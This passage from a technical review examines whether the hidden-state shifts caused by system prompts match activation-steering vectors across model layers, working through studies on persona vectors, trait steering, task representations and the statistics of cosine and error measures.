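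Under the same formula, the cosine can vary across layers. The shifts from two opposed instructions are probably similar in the early layers, since both add a system prompt of similar length and wording. If $s$ is 0.9 there, the cosine is only 0.22. If the two shifts become unrelated by the middle layers, the cosine rises to 0.71, and if they become exact opposites it reaches 1. Such a rise would usefully show where the model starts to treat the two instructions differently, but it would not show that a vector made from other material points in the same direction as the prompt's shift.

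Reusing examples inflates agreement further. Suppose there are $N$ examples on each side, no real difference between the sides, and $d$ coordinates that each vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two averages then has a length of about $\sqrt{2d/N}$. When the same examples are projected onto that difference, they appear to fall into two groups about that many standard deviations apart. With 1,000 dimensions and 50 examples a side, the gap is 6.3 standard deviations, and it would disappear with new examples. Real hidden states vary along fewer independent directions than this, so the inflation is smaller in practice.

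Testing on new questions removes the inflation from reused examples, but some agreement still comes from using the same instructions to build the vector and to test it.

### How prompt shifts vary from token to token

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how strongly a sycophantic instruction shifts each token's state at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The shift was large on some tokens and very small on others. They saw similar variation for other traits and models. The shifts were consistently larger on sentence markers and at what they call branching points, where the reply could turn more or less sycophantic.

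The tokens with the strongest shifts stayed fairly constant across layers, except in some layers where the instruction adds almost nothing new. If the same tokens dominate an average of raw shifts at every layer, a change in the averaged cosine between layers is less likely to come from a change in how the tokens are weighted. The average would still mostly describe sentence boundaries and turning points, though, and could miss the instruction's effect elsewhere in the reply.

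The pattern also suggested that a token's own uninstructed state might reveal how strongly a prompt will shift it. Heyman and Vandeputte built a steering method on this idea, called Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). It keeps one direction per layer but multiplies it by a strength for each token:

$$\lambda(h) = \max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the token's state before steering, and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. In the version relevant here, training minimises the squared difference between the steered and prompted states. The method has a single-layer form and an all-layer form. Heyman and Vandeputte compared both with constant steering, which adds the same vector to every token.

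### The layerwise error between prompted and steered states

To see how closely each method reproduces a prompt's effect, they computed a relative error for each token at each layer:

$$e_l = \frac{\|\Delta_l - S_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}$$

In this formula, $\Delta_l$ is the accumulated prompt shift and $S_l$ is the total change that steering has made to the state by layer $l$. An error of 0 means that steering reproduces the prompted state exactly, and an error of 1 means that the steered state is as far from the prompted state as the unsteered state was. The errors are averages over responses that the model wrote under instruction to held-out questions. The three models were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

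For methods that steer one layer, the error is exactly 1 before that layer, because steering hasn't changed the states yet. At the steered layer it spikes above 1, so by this measure the steered states are less like the prompted ones than the unsteered states are. In later layers it dips below 1. The other models and traits showed similar trends.

The spike need not mean that the steering vector points the wrong way. Let $c$ be the cosine between $S_l$ and $\Delta_l$, and let $k$ be the length of $S_l$ divided by the length of $\Delta_l$. Then

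$$e_l^2 = 1 + k^2 - 2kc$$

Even when the cosine is 1, the error exceeds 1 if steering moves the state more than twice as far as the prompt does. Constant steering will do this on every token that the prompt barely affects. Suppose the prompt shifts one token by 1 unit and another by 10, and steering shifts both by 5.5 units in the same direction as the prompt. The errors are 4.5 and 0.45, which average about 2.5.

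A low error is more informative about direction. If the error is below 1, the formula implies that the cosine is at least $\sqrt{1 - e_l^2}$. An error of 0.9 guarantees a cosine of at least 0.44, and an error of 0.5 guarantees at least 0.87. The bound holds for each token but only roughly for averages. The dip in the later layers is therefore evidence of some agreement in direction between the prompt's shift and the effects of steering at an earlier layer, after the intervening layers have transformed those effects. In the two examples that Heyman and Vandeputte show in detail, a constant vector was added at layer 16, and by layer 26 its effect had begun to vary across tokens as the prompt's effect does.

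PSR at all layers had the lowest errors. As a reference, the paper measures the error between the shifts from two different instructions for the same trait. From layer 10 onwards in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, PSR's error on sycophancy was significantly lower than this reference. The paper describes this as surprising, but averaging explains part of it. Suppose that each of five instructions produces a common shift plus an unrelated part of its own. Two of the instructions' shifts then differ by 1.41 times the length of that individual part, while one instruction's shift differs from the average of all five by only 0.89 times that length. A method that learned only the average shift would therefore already be closer to each instruction's shift than the other instructions' shifts are.

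If paraphrases of one request produce noticeably different shifts, no single steering vector can match all of them perfectly, so a layer profile has a ceiling below 1. A study could measure that ceiling by computing the cosine similarity between the paraphrases' shifts at every layer.

Some instructions may not correspond to a single direction. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained their methods on formatting instructions, such as answering in lower case or without commas, in Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models. The training error barely improved for several types of instruction. They conclude that one direction per layer, even with a strength that varies by token, cannot capture what these prompts do. The cosine profile for such an instruction could therefore be low at every depth even if the measurement is correct.

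### Similar states from dissimilar vectors

Different steering vectors can produce states close to the prompted ones. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the sycophancy vectors that their methods learned for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. PSR and constant steering, applied at all layers, both produced states close to the prompted ones from the early middle layers onwards, but their vectors had low cosine similarity with each other even in those layers.

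They attribute this to training the vectors of all layers together, which lets one layer's vector supply what another's leaves out. Each vector then reflects what later layers need as well as what happens at its own depth. The relative sizes of the vectors and the accumulated shift make this possible. If the accumulated shift is 10 units long and the vector at a given layer adds only 1 unit, two methods could add vectors at right angles to each other there and both stay within 10 per cent of the prompted state.

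The single-layer vectors resembled one another more and were nearly orthogonal to the all-layer vectors, which fits the difference between local and accumulated shifts. Among the layer 16 vectors, the ordinary difference-in-means vector was most similar to those of the PSR variants that had learned to imitate prompted states. This is the closest these measurements come to showing that a standard steering vector points in the same direction as a prompt-induced shift, but the agreement is built in because both kinds of vector come from responses to the same instructions.

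The cosine at a given layer depends on which steering vector the experimenter picks. An all-layer vector could have a cosine near zero with the accumulated prompt shift even if the method as a whole reproduces that shift well. Heyman and Vandeputte recommend studying what a prompt does at one layer by replacing only that layer's prompt effect in an otherwise prompted run.

### Projections onto vectors built from opposed prompts

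*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) measures how far system prompts separate the states along a steering direction, rather than the error between states. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (80 layers) and Qwen3.6-27B (64 layers). For honesty, they wrote 50 training scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest system prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. For compassion, they used 50 emotionally difficult messages with system prompts that call for a caring or a dismissive reply.

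The model wrote its own response under each prompt, and the experimenters averaged the hidden states over the response tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression classifier, which finds the weighted sum of coordinates that best separates two groups. The steering direction is the classifier's weights, scaled to length one.

At layers 15, 32, 48 and 64, they plotted the projections of the aligned and misaligned states and measured the gap between them with Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group. For dishonesty, the groups overlapped somewhat, and the separation peaked around layer 32 before levelling off. For dismissiveness, the groups hardly overlapped even in the early layers.

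This is the closest any of the four studies comes to showing a peak in the middle layers. If the layers belong to the 80-layer Llama model, on which most of the study is based, layer 32 is at a relative depth of 0.40. Because the study measured only four layers, the true maximum could lie anywhere between layers 15 and 48. The curve then flattens instead of falling, and the last measurement is at a depth of 0.80, so the study doesn't show what happens just before the output.

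Growth by a common factor cannot have produced this peak, because it scales the gap and the spread equally and leaves Cohen's d unchanged, but a change in the spread alone could have. If the gap doubles from 10 to 20 between two layers while the spread grows from 2 to 5, Cohen's d falls from 5 to 4 even though the prompts push the states further apart along the direction. A cosine would depend on how much of the shift lies off the direction, which Cohen's d does not measure.

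Built-in agreement affects this study more than any of the others, because the experimenters projected onto the direction the same activations they had used to fit the classifier. With about 50 examples a side and thousands of dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two groups. The direction does contain information about honesty, since adding it made the model more honest in scenarios outside the training set, but the measured separation is probably too large at every layer. The two sides also contain different responses. Compassionate and dismissive replies use different words, which may be why their activations separate so early, while an honest and an evasive account of the same mistake can share most of their vocabulary.

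Herbster and colleagues also report the cosine at every layer between the logistic-regression direction and the plain difference in means, which here is the average shift from the malicious to the aligned prompt, including the effect of the different responses. This has the form of the layer profile in question, but both directions come from the same activations, so the high agreement is almost entirely a product of the construction. The averages over layers are 0.99 for compassion in Llama, 0.98 for compassion in Qwen, 0.94 for honesty in Llama and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen. The last figure shows that changing only the fitting method, on identical data, can lower the cosine to 0.80. Herbster and colleagues explain that where the two groups overlap more, the classifier rotates its direction to separate them better.

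They also found that in Llama, ordinary tokens from general instructions and exam questions had projections around or below the threshold that separates honest from dishonest states, although nothing in them was dishonest. A low projection by itself is therefore poor evidence that a prompt has pushed a model towards dishonesty. Comparing projections from runs with and without the prompt avoids this problem.

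Anthropic's "Persona Vectors" takes a similar reading at the last token of the prompt and uses it to predict how strongly the response will show a trait. According to the list that Heyman and Vandeputte reused, its steering worked best at layer 16 (relative depth 0.50) for all three traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best layers were 16 (0.57) for hallucination and 20 (0.71) for evil and sycophancy.

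A shift's projection onto a persona vector can predict the trait score very well even when the shift is poorly aligned with the vector. For example, five prompts could produce shifts that extend 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units along the vector and 20 units at right angles to it. If the trait score rises linearly with the projection, the correlation is perfect, but the cosines range only from 0.05 to 0.24. The correlation is what matters for monitoring, but it can't show whether prompt-induced shifts and steering vectors have the same direction.

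### Why raw-state cosines stay high

The highest agreement between prompting and another way of changing a model comes from comparing hidden states without subtracting a baseline. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned ten versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 10,000 dialogues that express a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion. Their "personality vectors" are differences between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of the original, so they are not steering vectors in the sense used here. But they also compared the models' hidden states at every layer while the models answered a personality questionnaire.

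The cosine between the original model's states and a fine-tuned model's states fell steadily with depth, with larger drops after about layer 16 for some traits. When Sun and colleagues gave the original model a personality instruction, the cosine stayed above 0.90 at every layer, which they interpret as strong alignment between personality from a prompt and personality from training. On school mathematics problems, the original and fine-tuned models' states showed no significant differences.

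Unlike the vectors of Herbster and colleagues, the fine-tuned models did not learn from the prompts under test, so little agreement comes from shared material. The trouble is that both states contain the same large common part. Let $h$ be the original model's state without an instruction. The prompt adds a shift $\Delta$ and fine-tuning adds a shift $\Gamma$. For simplicity, suppose that both are at right angles to $h$ and $\rho$ times as long, with a cosine of $c$ between them. Then

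$$\cos(h + \Delta,\ h + \Gamma) = \frac{1 + \rho^2 c}{1 + \rho^2}$$

| Length of each shift relative to the state | Shifts opposed ($c=-1$) | Shifts unrelated ($c=0$) | Shifts identical ($c=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If the shifts are a fifth as long as the state, the raw cosine exceeds 0.90 even when the prompt and the fine-tuning push in opposite directions. A value above 0.90 is therefore weak evidence about $c$ unless the shifts are long. The steady fall in cosine between the original and fine-tuned models is also ambiguous. With no prompt, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$, which depends only on the length of the fine-tuning shift. The curve starts near 1 because fine-tuning changes the early states little, and it falls as the differences accumulate, whatever their direction.

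If the shifts are equally long, the prompted state is closer than the unprompted state to the fine-tuned one only if $c$ is greater than about 0.5. So if prompting raises the raw cosine at a given layer, as the description of the two curves suggests for the deeper layers, the prompt and the fine-tuning probably push in related directions there. Sun and colleagues could measure how related the directions are by subtracting the original model's unprompted state from both the prompted and fine-tuned states. They could also pair each instruction with the wrong fine-tuned model. If an introversion prompt came as close to the extraverted model as an extraversion prompt does, the similarity would come from personality prompts in general.

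Their weight differences suggest that this second possibility is real. All ten had cosines above 0.3 with one another, even though they include high and low versions of the same trait. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the fact that all the fine-tuning used conversations that express a personality. Prompt shifts may have a similar common part, since any instruction changes the model's state in some ways that do not depend on the instruction's content. A steering vector built from opposite prompts loses that part in the subtraction, while a shift measured against no instruction keeps it. By the formula for built-in agreement, a cosine of 0.3 between opposite shifts would limit their cosine with the steering vector to 0.59, even in the most favourable setting.

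### Persona prompts and independently built empathy vectors

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* builds its steering vectors from replies to people seeking support on Reddit, which are unrelated to the prompts. Human annotators had rated such replies for emotional reactions (warmth and concern), interpretations (showing an understanding of the person's situation) and explorations (asking about it). Each vector is the average state at the last token of 100 replies that show the quality, minus the average over 100 replies that do not.

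They then prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with lines such as "You are a cynical person" and used "You are a person" as the baseline. Each model answered 200 support-seeking posts under each prompt, and the experimenters averaged the states over the response tokens at layer 15, where steering had worked on all three models. A classifier scored the responses from 0 to 2.

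The cynical persona lowered the emotional-reaction score by 0.55 in Llama, 0.74 in Qwen and 0.39 in Mistral. Yet the largest change that any persona caused in what they call the projection was 0.055. This measure is the cosine between the whole response state and the emotional-reaction vector, so the large common part of the state affects it too. For a shift that is small compared with the state, the change in this cosine is approximately

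$$\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|h\|}\Big(\cos(\Delta, v) - \cos(h, v)\cos(\Delta, h)\Big)$$

When the steering vector is at right angles to the state, a shift a fifth as long as the state changes the measure by at most about 0.2. A change of 0.055 could come from a shift of that length with a cosine of roughly 0.28 to the steering vector, or from a much shorter shift that is perfectly aligned with it. Steering directly with the vector provides a useful reference in Llama and Mistral, where it moved both the score and the projection. In Qwen, even steering moved the projection only weakly, so the comparison is less informative.

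The decomposition of the shifts does not have this problem. For each persona, the experimenters averaged the change from the baseline over the 200 posts and computed what share of its squared length lies in the space spanned by the three empathy vectors. The shares averaged 2.6 per cent in Llama, 3.1 per cent in Qwen and 3.0 per cent in Mistral. The square root of a share is the cosine between the shift and the nearest direction in that space, so these shares correspond to cosines of 0.16 to 0.18. The cosine with any one of the three vectors cannot be higher. The agreement is small, though these cosines are still about six times the 0.03 or so that a random three-dimensional space would give.

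The remaining 97 per cent has structure and is not just noise. After the experimenters removed the part of the shifts along the empathy vectors, the five strongest patterns in what was left accounted for 27 to 30 per cent of its variance.

 

The 3 per cent does not measure how well an empathy instruction agrees with an empathy vector, though. Only two of the ten personas, the empathetic and the cynical one, are closely related to empathy. The others are descriptions such as "engineer", "female" or "Republican supporter", and there is no reason to expect most of the change they cause to lie along empathy directions. The experiments also included direct instructions, such as "Respond empathetically to the seeker", but only to compare scores. Decomposing the shifts those instructions cause would be a much better test of the agreement.

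Other features of the measurement could also lower the agreement. The vectors come from the last token of a reply, while the shifts are averaged over the reply. The responses differ between personas, so each shift includes the effect of different words. The vectors also depend on the examples used to build them. Rebuilding the Llama vectors from replies matched on the other two qualities changed the cosine between the emotional-reaction and interpretation vectors from −0.40 to −0.12.

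Across the four studies, agreement looks high where the steering direction came from the same prompts as the shift, and low where it came from other people's writing. Using the same prompts for both the shift and the direction could produce this gap by building in agreement. But the studies also differ in their traits, prompts and measures, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from how the direction was made.

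| Study and measure | Layers covered | Vector from similar prompts? | Pattern with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyman and Vandeputte: error between prompted and steered states | Every layer, three models | Yes | Single-layer steering: error of 1, a spike at the steered layer, then below 1. No late loss of agreement described |
| Herbster and colleagues: separation along the honesty direction | Four layers | Yes, and the same activations | Rise to a peak near layer 32, then a plateau |
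| Herbster and colleagues: separation along the compassion direction | Four layers | Yes, and the same activations | Clear separation from the early layers |
| Herbster and colleagues: cosine between two ways of fitting the direction | Every layer, two models | Yes, and the same activations | Averages of 0.80 to 0.99; no rise, peak and fall described |
| Sun and colleagues: raw states, original against fine-tuned model | Every layer, one model | No prompt involved | Steady fall |
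| Sun and colleagues: raw states, prompted against fine-tuned model | Every layer, one model | No, but no steering vector either | Above 0.90 throughout |
| *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*: share of the shift along three vectors | Layer 15 only, three models | No | Cannot show one |

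## How the form of the prompt's effect changes with depth

A single steering vector can match a prompt's effect only to the extent that the prompt shifts every hidden state in the same way. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the length of a prompt's shift varies from token to token. Its direction may also vary between input texts, more at some depths than at others. If a prompt shifts all inputs in the same way in the middle layers but shifts each one differently near the output, agreement with any single vector should fall near the output, and normalization would not be the cause.

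### Fitting one map to a prompt's effect

Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave models the same inputs after two different prompts. One pair of prompts, used with 1,920 short stories, was "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded the state at the last token before the answer in every layer and looked for one rule that turns every story's state under the first prompt into its state under the second. They used three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) on three sets of texts, and three models that also read images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) on three sets of images.

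They fitted five kinds of map, each including the previous one as a special case. Here $x$ is a state under the first prompt, and the other symbols are fitted parameters.

| Map | Formula | What it can do to the set of states |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x + b$ | Add the same vector to every state |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | $b + c(x-a)Q$ | Also rotate or reflect the set, and stretch it equally in all directions |
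| Rotation with scaling by axis | $b + (x-a)QD$ | Also stretch each rotated axis by its own amount |
| Affine | $b + (x-a)M$ | Also mix coordinates in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | $b + g(x-a)$ | Also bend the set, using a small neural network $g$ |

Adding an ordinary steering vector is a translation. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map on four fifths of the inputs and scored it on the remaining fifth. Each map's score is the share of the squared distance between the two sets of states that it removes beyond what the simpler map before it removes.

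The translation score has a direct link to the cosine. Let $\Delta_i$ be the shift of input $i$ between the two prompts and $\bar\Delta$ the average shift. The best translation adds $\bar\Delta$ to every state. Ignoring the difference between fitted and held-out inputs, it removes the share

$$R_T^2 = \frac{\|\bar\Delta\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}_i\,\|\Delta_i\|^2}$$

If all the shifts are equally long, the average cosine between the individual shifts and any fixed vector cannot exceed $R_T$, the square root of the translation share. This limit is 0.95 for a translation share of 0.9, 0.71 for a share of 0.5, and 0.45 for a share of 0.2. When the translation share falls with depth, the highest average cosine that any steering vector could reach also falls.

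### Small, uniform shifts early and large, varied shifts late

Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured how much a prompt changes the states by dividing the squared distance between the two sets of states by the squared size of the first set. This ratio was between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ in the early layers, grew almost steadily with depth, and reached $10^{-1}$ to 1 at the top. Because the ratio is squared, the shift is roughly 1 to 10 per cent as long as the state in the early layers and 32 to 100 per cent at the top. The shift therefore grows faster with depth than the states do.

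The growth appears in all six groups of prompt pairs in the study. Pairs whose first prompt was unrelated to the input, such as "What is the capital of France?", changed the states most. Pairs of yes/no questions about the same attribute, such as whether a text expresses joy and whether it expresses sadness, changed them least. The pairs with an irrelevant first prompt are probably closest to a comparison between an instruction and no instruction, which the study did not make.

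Translation accounts for the largest share of the explained change. It dominates in the early layers and remains substantial throughout. The more flexible maps explain additional change mainly in the middle and deep layers, and most in the final layers. OPT-2.7B relied less on translation in its early layers than the other two language models, perhaps because it is not instruction-tuned. BLIP-2 relied more on translation in its late layers than the other two image models.

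The distances between inputs also suggest that late shifts vary. Under the emotion prompt, stories with the same emotion should move closer together and stories with different emotions further apart. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that the arrangement of the states matched the prompted task better in deeper layers, and that the arrangements under the two prompts clearly separated in the top layers. Adding the same vector to every state leaves all the distances unchanged, so joyful and angry stories must have moved in different directions to produce this grouping.

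A fall in cosine at late layers could be a real feature of the prompt's effect. Suppose half the stories are joyful and half angry, and the emotion prompt gives each a common shift of 3 units plus a perpendicular shift of 4 units, in opposite directions for the two emotions. Each total shift is 5 units long and has a cosine of 0.6 with the common direction. The average shift has a cosine of 1 with that direction, because the perpendicular parts cancel. This kind of variation therefore lowers a profile that averages the cosines of individual examples, but may not show in one that averages the shifts before taking the cosine.

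The averaged profile can also fall if the average shift depends on the inputs. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the same pair of prompts, they fitted maps on the emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles. The share that translation explained dropped markedly in the deeper layers. Maps fitted on the writing-style passages transferred better to the stories. Building a steering vector from one kind of text and measuring a prompt's shift on another could therefore lower agreement in the late layers, even after averaging over many examples.

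In the early layers, a shift can be the same for every text and still depend on how the prompt is worded. Cheng and Kriegeskorte refitted the maps using three rewordings of the emotion prompt and scored them against the original wording. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the refitted maps did nearly as well as the original ones, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, with rewordings of a question about artistic style, the refitted maps came close to the original ones only in the deeper layers. This gives another reason, besides noise, for agreement to rise through the early layers, since a steering vector built from differently worded prompts would share little with an early shift that mostly reflects wording. Using more texts would not fix this, but averaging over many wordings might.

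The split between the maps is less certain than the overall trend. An affine map for Llama-3-8B has nearly 17 million entries, and the experimenters had about 1,500 stories to fit it on. Scoring on held-out inputs keeps an overfitted map from counting as a success, but the scores probably understate what an affine map could explain with more data.

### Patching the maps into a single layer

A map could explain most of the change in the states and still miss the part that affects the answer. To check this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran the model under the first prompt on a held-out input, replaced the last token's state at one layer with the mapped state, and let the model generate up to 50 more tokens. A keyword program scored whether the answer addressed the second prompt's question and whether it was correct. For reference, they also patched in the real state from the second prompt. Even with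 that patch, the first prompt's tokens remain in the context and later layers can still attend to them, so the result can differ from using the second prompt throughout.

Translation alone changed behaviour substantially, and each more flexible map brought the answers closer to those from the reference. The affine map was the first that nearly recovered the second prompt's arrangement of the states. The nonlinear map improved on the affine map, but by less than the affine map had improved on the map before it.

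The printed examples from LLaVA-OneVision show that a uniform shift (translation) at layer 22 of 28 can reproduce the effect of some prompt changes but not others. When the first prompt asked whether there were people in an image and the second asked how many, translation changed most of the "yes" answers to the same number as the reference and left "no" unchanged for images without people. A single vector can produce different numbers because the states it acts on already differ from image to image. When the first prompt instead asked for the capital of France, translation changed "Paris" to "two" almost regardless of the image, while rotation with uniform scaling matched the reference for five of the seven images. The count must have been present in the states under the irrelevant prompt, but in directions that the later layers did not use for the answer. Adding a steering vector there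 would have made the model answer with a number without determining which one.

### Where trait directions turn

Cheng and Kriegeskorte prompted models for a label or a count. For character traits, *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence about changes of direction. Izawa and colleagues built persona vectors for six traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built separate vectors from the inputs and outputs of each attention and feed-forward block, and computed the cosine between the vectors from every pair of layers.

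For all six traits, the trait direction in the residual stream changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention block, and then stayed stable to the final layer. The turn came at layer 20 in Qwen (relative depth 0.71) and layer 14 in Llama (0.44). Its location suggests that the attention block brings in much of the information that distinguishes the trait, either from the instruction or from earlier words of the response. Izawa and colleagues attribute most of the block's contribution to three of its attention heads, the parallel units that each read from other tokens.

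The vectors built from each block's own output followed a different pattern. Before the turn, those from neighbouring attention and feed-forward blocks pointed in opposite directions, and after it the outputs were largely at right angles to one another. The direction in the stream can stay stable after the turn only if these later outputs are short compared with the vector already there. For example, seven more layers with two blocks each add 14 outputs. If these are at right angles to the existing vector and to each other, and each is 10 per cent as long as that vector, the final cosine with the direction just after the turn is 0.94. At 30 per cent, it would be 0.67.

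Because the direction turns, a fixed-vector comparison depends heavily on the layer the vector comes from. A vector taken after the turn would have a low cosine with the trait directions of the early layers and a high cosine from the turn to the last layer, so the curve would step up and not fall late. A vector taken just before the turn would give a late fall, even if a prompt's shift agreed equally well with each layer's own vector. The heatmaps do not include a prompt's shift measured against no instruction, so they can't show whether that shift turns at the same layer.

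Izawa and colleagues checked whether the turn reflected a general change in how the model processes text. They averaged the hidden states of responses to 1,000 questions from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, and computed the same layer-by-layer cosines. In Llama, these ordinary states did not change sharply at the layer where the trait directions turned. In Qwen, they showed a somewhat similar structure, but the trait directions changed much more abruptly.

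This is evidence against a purely generic cause, but the control is not very strict. Raw states keep the large shared component that subtraction removes from a persona vector, and that component can hide a change in the rest of the state. A stricter control would use the difference between two sets of responses unrelated to character, such as answers about cooking and answers about sport. If those differences also turned at layer 14 in Llama, the turn would not be specific to traits.

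The single turn also does not appear in every model. Gemma-3-12B showed several sharp changes of direction, and Qwen3-30B, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units, showed no clear transition point. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread a capability over more layers, and that differences in normalization and attention may matter too. The two models with a single turn have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Many models used in steering research are that size, which may make the pattern look more general than it is.

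### Instructions and demonstrations of the same task

If the middle layers hold an abstract representation of a task, two prompts that request the same task in different ways should produce similar states there. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with demonstrations, such as a list of countries and their capitals. The study used 50 simple tasks and focused on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

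Each form of prompt has its own function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 attention heads with the largest effects. A head's average output is taken at the last token, over prompts for the task that the model answered correctly. Its effect is how much the probability of the correct answer rises when this average replaces the head's output on an uninformative prompt. For demonstrations, the uninformative prompts had shuffled answers. For instructions, they were random tokens, unrelated Wikipedia text or instructions for other tasks, matched for length and probability.

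In the best models, adding a function vector from instructions raised accuracy without any instruction from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent. But the two forms of prompt mostly used different heads. Of the 20 heads for each, they shared 7 in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. This is more than ten times the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 20 heads would share 0.6 on average in the smaller model, which has 672 heads, and 0.4 in the larger, which has 1,024.

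In the base models, the heads used only for instructions were on average several layers deeper than the demonstration heads. In the instruction-tuned models, the two groups were at almost the same depth. The shared heads tended to be in later layers. Davidson and colleagues compared the shared heads' average outputs under instructions and under demonstrations, and found that the cosine similarity was generally higher in later layers, with no clear difference between base and tuned models. Outputs were more similar between short and long instructions than between instructions and demonstrations.

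Taken alone, this goes against the idea that agreement falls with depth, since two ways of asking for the same task led to more similar outputs in later layers. But the test is limited because each model has at most seven shared heads, and the comparison covers the outputs of single heads, not the shift accumulated in the residual stream. The outputs also have no baseline subtracted, which can raise the cosine.

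Davidson and colleagues also combined the heads identified using instructions with average outputs from demonstrations, and the reverse. Both combinations did worse than the matched vectors, but heads from instructions with outputs from demonstrations usually lost less accuracy. Instructions may also spread their effect over more heads. Among the top 20 heads, the average effect for demonstrations was between 2.2 and 4.8 times that for instructions, depending on the model. A steering vector built from examples could therefore miss part of what an instruction does, even if both make the model perform the same task. Davidson and colleagues did not find a common representation using function vectors, but they note that this doesn't prove none exists.

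### Does a middle-layer representation explain the pattern?

If the three-phase curve reflects an abstract representation in the middle layers that later layers convert into specific words, the early layers must first condense their input into that representation.

*From Compression to Expression* (2025), a study of tasks given by demonstrations, provides the most direct support. At each layer, it measured the ratio of how much hidden states vary within a task to how far apart different tasks are. This ratio fell through the early layers and rose again in the deeper ones, forming a U shape. Models with random weights produced a flat line, so the shape comes from training. The lowest point also matched the best layer from which to take a task vector, a single hidden state that makes a model perform the task when inserted into another run. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning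 in transformers* (2026) examined task vectors in transformers trained to predict the next state in a sequence. These vectors encoded which task the sequence probably came from, but showed no significant encoding of the sequence's own statistics.

The later half of this account fits the nested maps well, since late shifts depend on the input, group inputs by their answers and need more than a translation to reproduce. The early half fits less well because translation dominates from the early layers on, whereas we would expect a compact representation that forms gradually to produce the most uniform shifts in the middle.

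The difference between the two methods may explain this. Cheng and Kriegeskorte compare the same input under two prompts, so whatever is specific to the input largely cancels. The measure in *From Compression to Expression* doesn't pair inputs this way. Suppose the spread between inputs stays at 30 per cent of the state's length, while the distance between tasks grows from 3 per cent in the early layers to 30 per cent in the middle. The squared ratio of spread to distance then falls from 100 to 1. So the falling side of the U could come partly from the task's effect growing, without the model condensing anything. The rising side is harder to explain this way, because the distance between tasks would have to stop growing while the spread within tasks continued to.

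It is also unclear whether conversion to output begins late. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring matrix to intermediate states to see which token they would predict. The correct next token appeared roughly in the middle layers, and later layers mostly raised its probability. This suggests that the layers that are supposed to hold an abstract task already hold a specific answer, at least for easy predictions. A shift towards that answer would differ between inputs from the middle layers onwards, so agreement might start to fall earlier than the conjecture suggests.

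The trait directions in Qwen and Llama stay stable to the last layer, with no late conversion. One possible reason is that they are averages over many responses and tokens. If the late layers promote "wonderful" at one token and "brilliant" at another, the average keeps only what the two shifts have in common. Another possible reason is the task. When a question has a one-word answer, the state just before the answer has to differ between joyful and angry stories because the answer does. A sycophantic tone constrains the next word much less, so its shift could stay uniform until later in the network. Fitting Cheng and Kriegeskorte's maps to the effect of a sycophantic instruction, using the same response text with and without the instruction, would distinguish these two explanations.

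## Interventions: does the layer of best agreement matter for behaviour

The cosine compares a prompt's shift with a steering vector at one layer, but behaviour depends on what the later layers do with these changes to the state. A high cosine at layer 15 and a low one at layer 25 are therefore not enough to conclude that the two change behaviour through the same computation at layer 15 or through different ones at layer 25. Testing for a shared computation requires changing the states at a layer and measuring how the output changes.

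### Different directions with equal effects

When a behaviour is measured by one number, such as the log-odds that the model answers "yes", a small change $\delta$ to the state at some layer alters that number by about $g \cdot \delta$. Here $g$ is the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the number fastest. Changes with the same $g \cdot \delta$ therefore have about the same effect. If $g$ is (1, 1), the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each raise the number by about 1, even though the cosine between them is 0.

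A large model has room for many such directions. The squared cosines of mutually orthogonal directions with $g$ sum to at most 1, so up to 100 of them could each have a cosine of 0.1 with $g$. A change along any of these would have to be ten times as long as a change along $g$ to match it.

Two changes can also have a high cosine but different effects. If $g$ is (0, 1), the changes (10, 1) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 0.995, but the first raises the number by 1 and the second leaves it unchanged.

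Non-identifiability means that the direction that produced a change in behaviour cannot be identified from the change alone. The number of possible directions falls slowly as more of the output has to match. For small changes, matching 100 output values still leaves 3,484 free directions in a 3,584-dimensional state.

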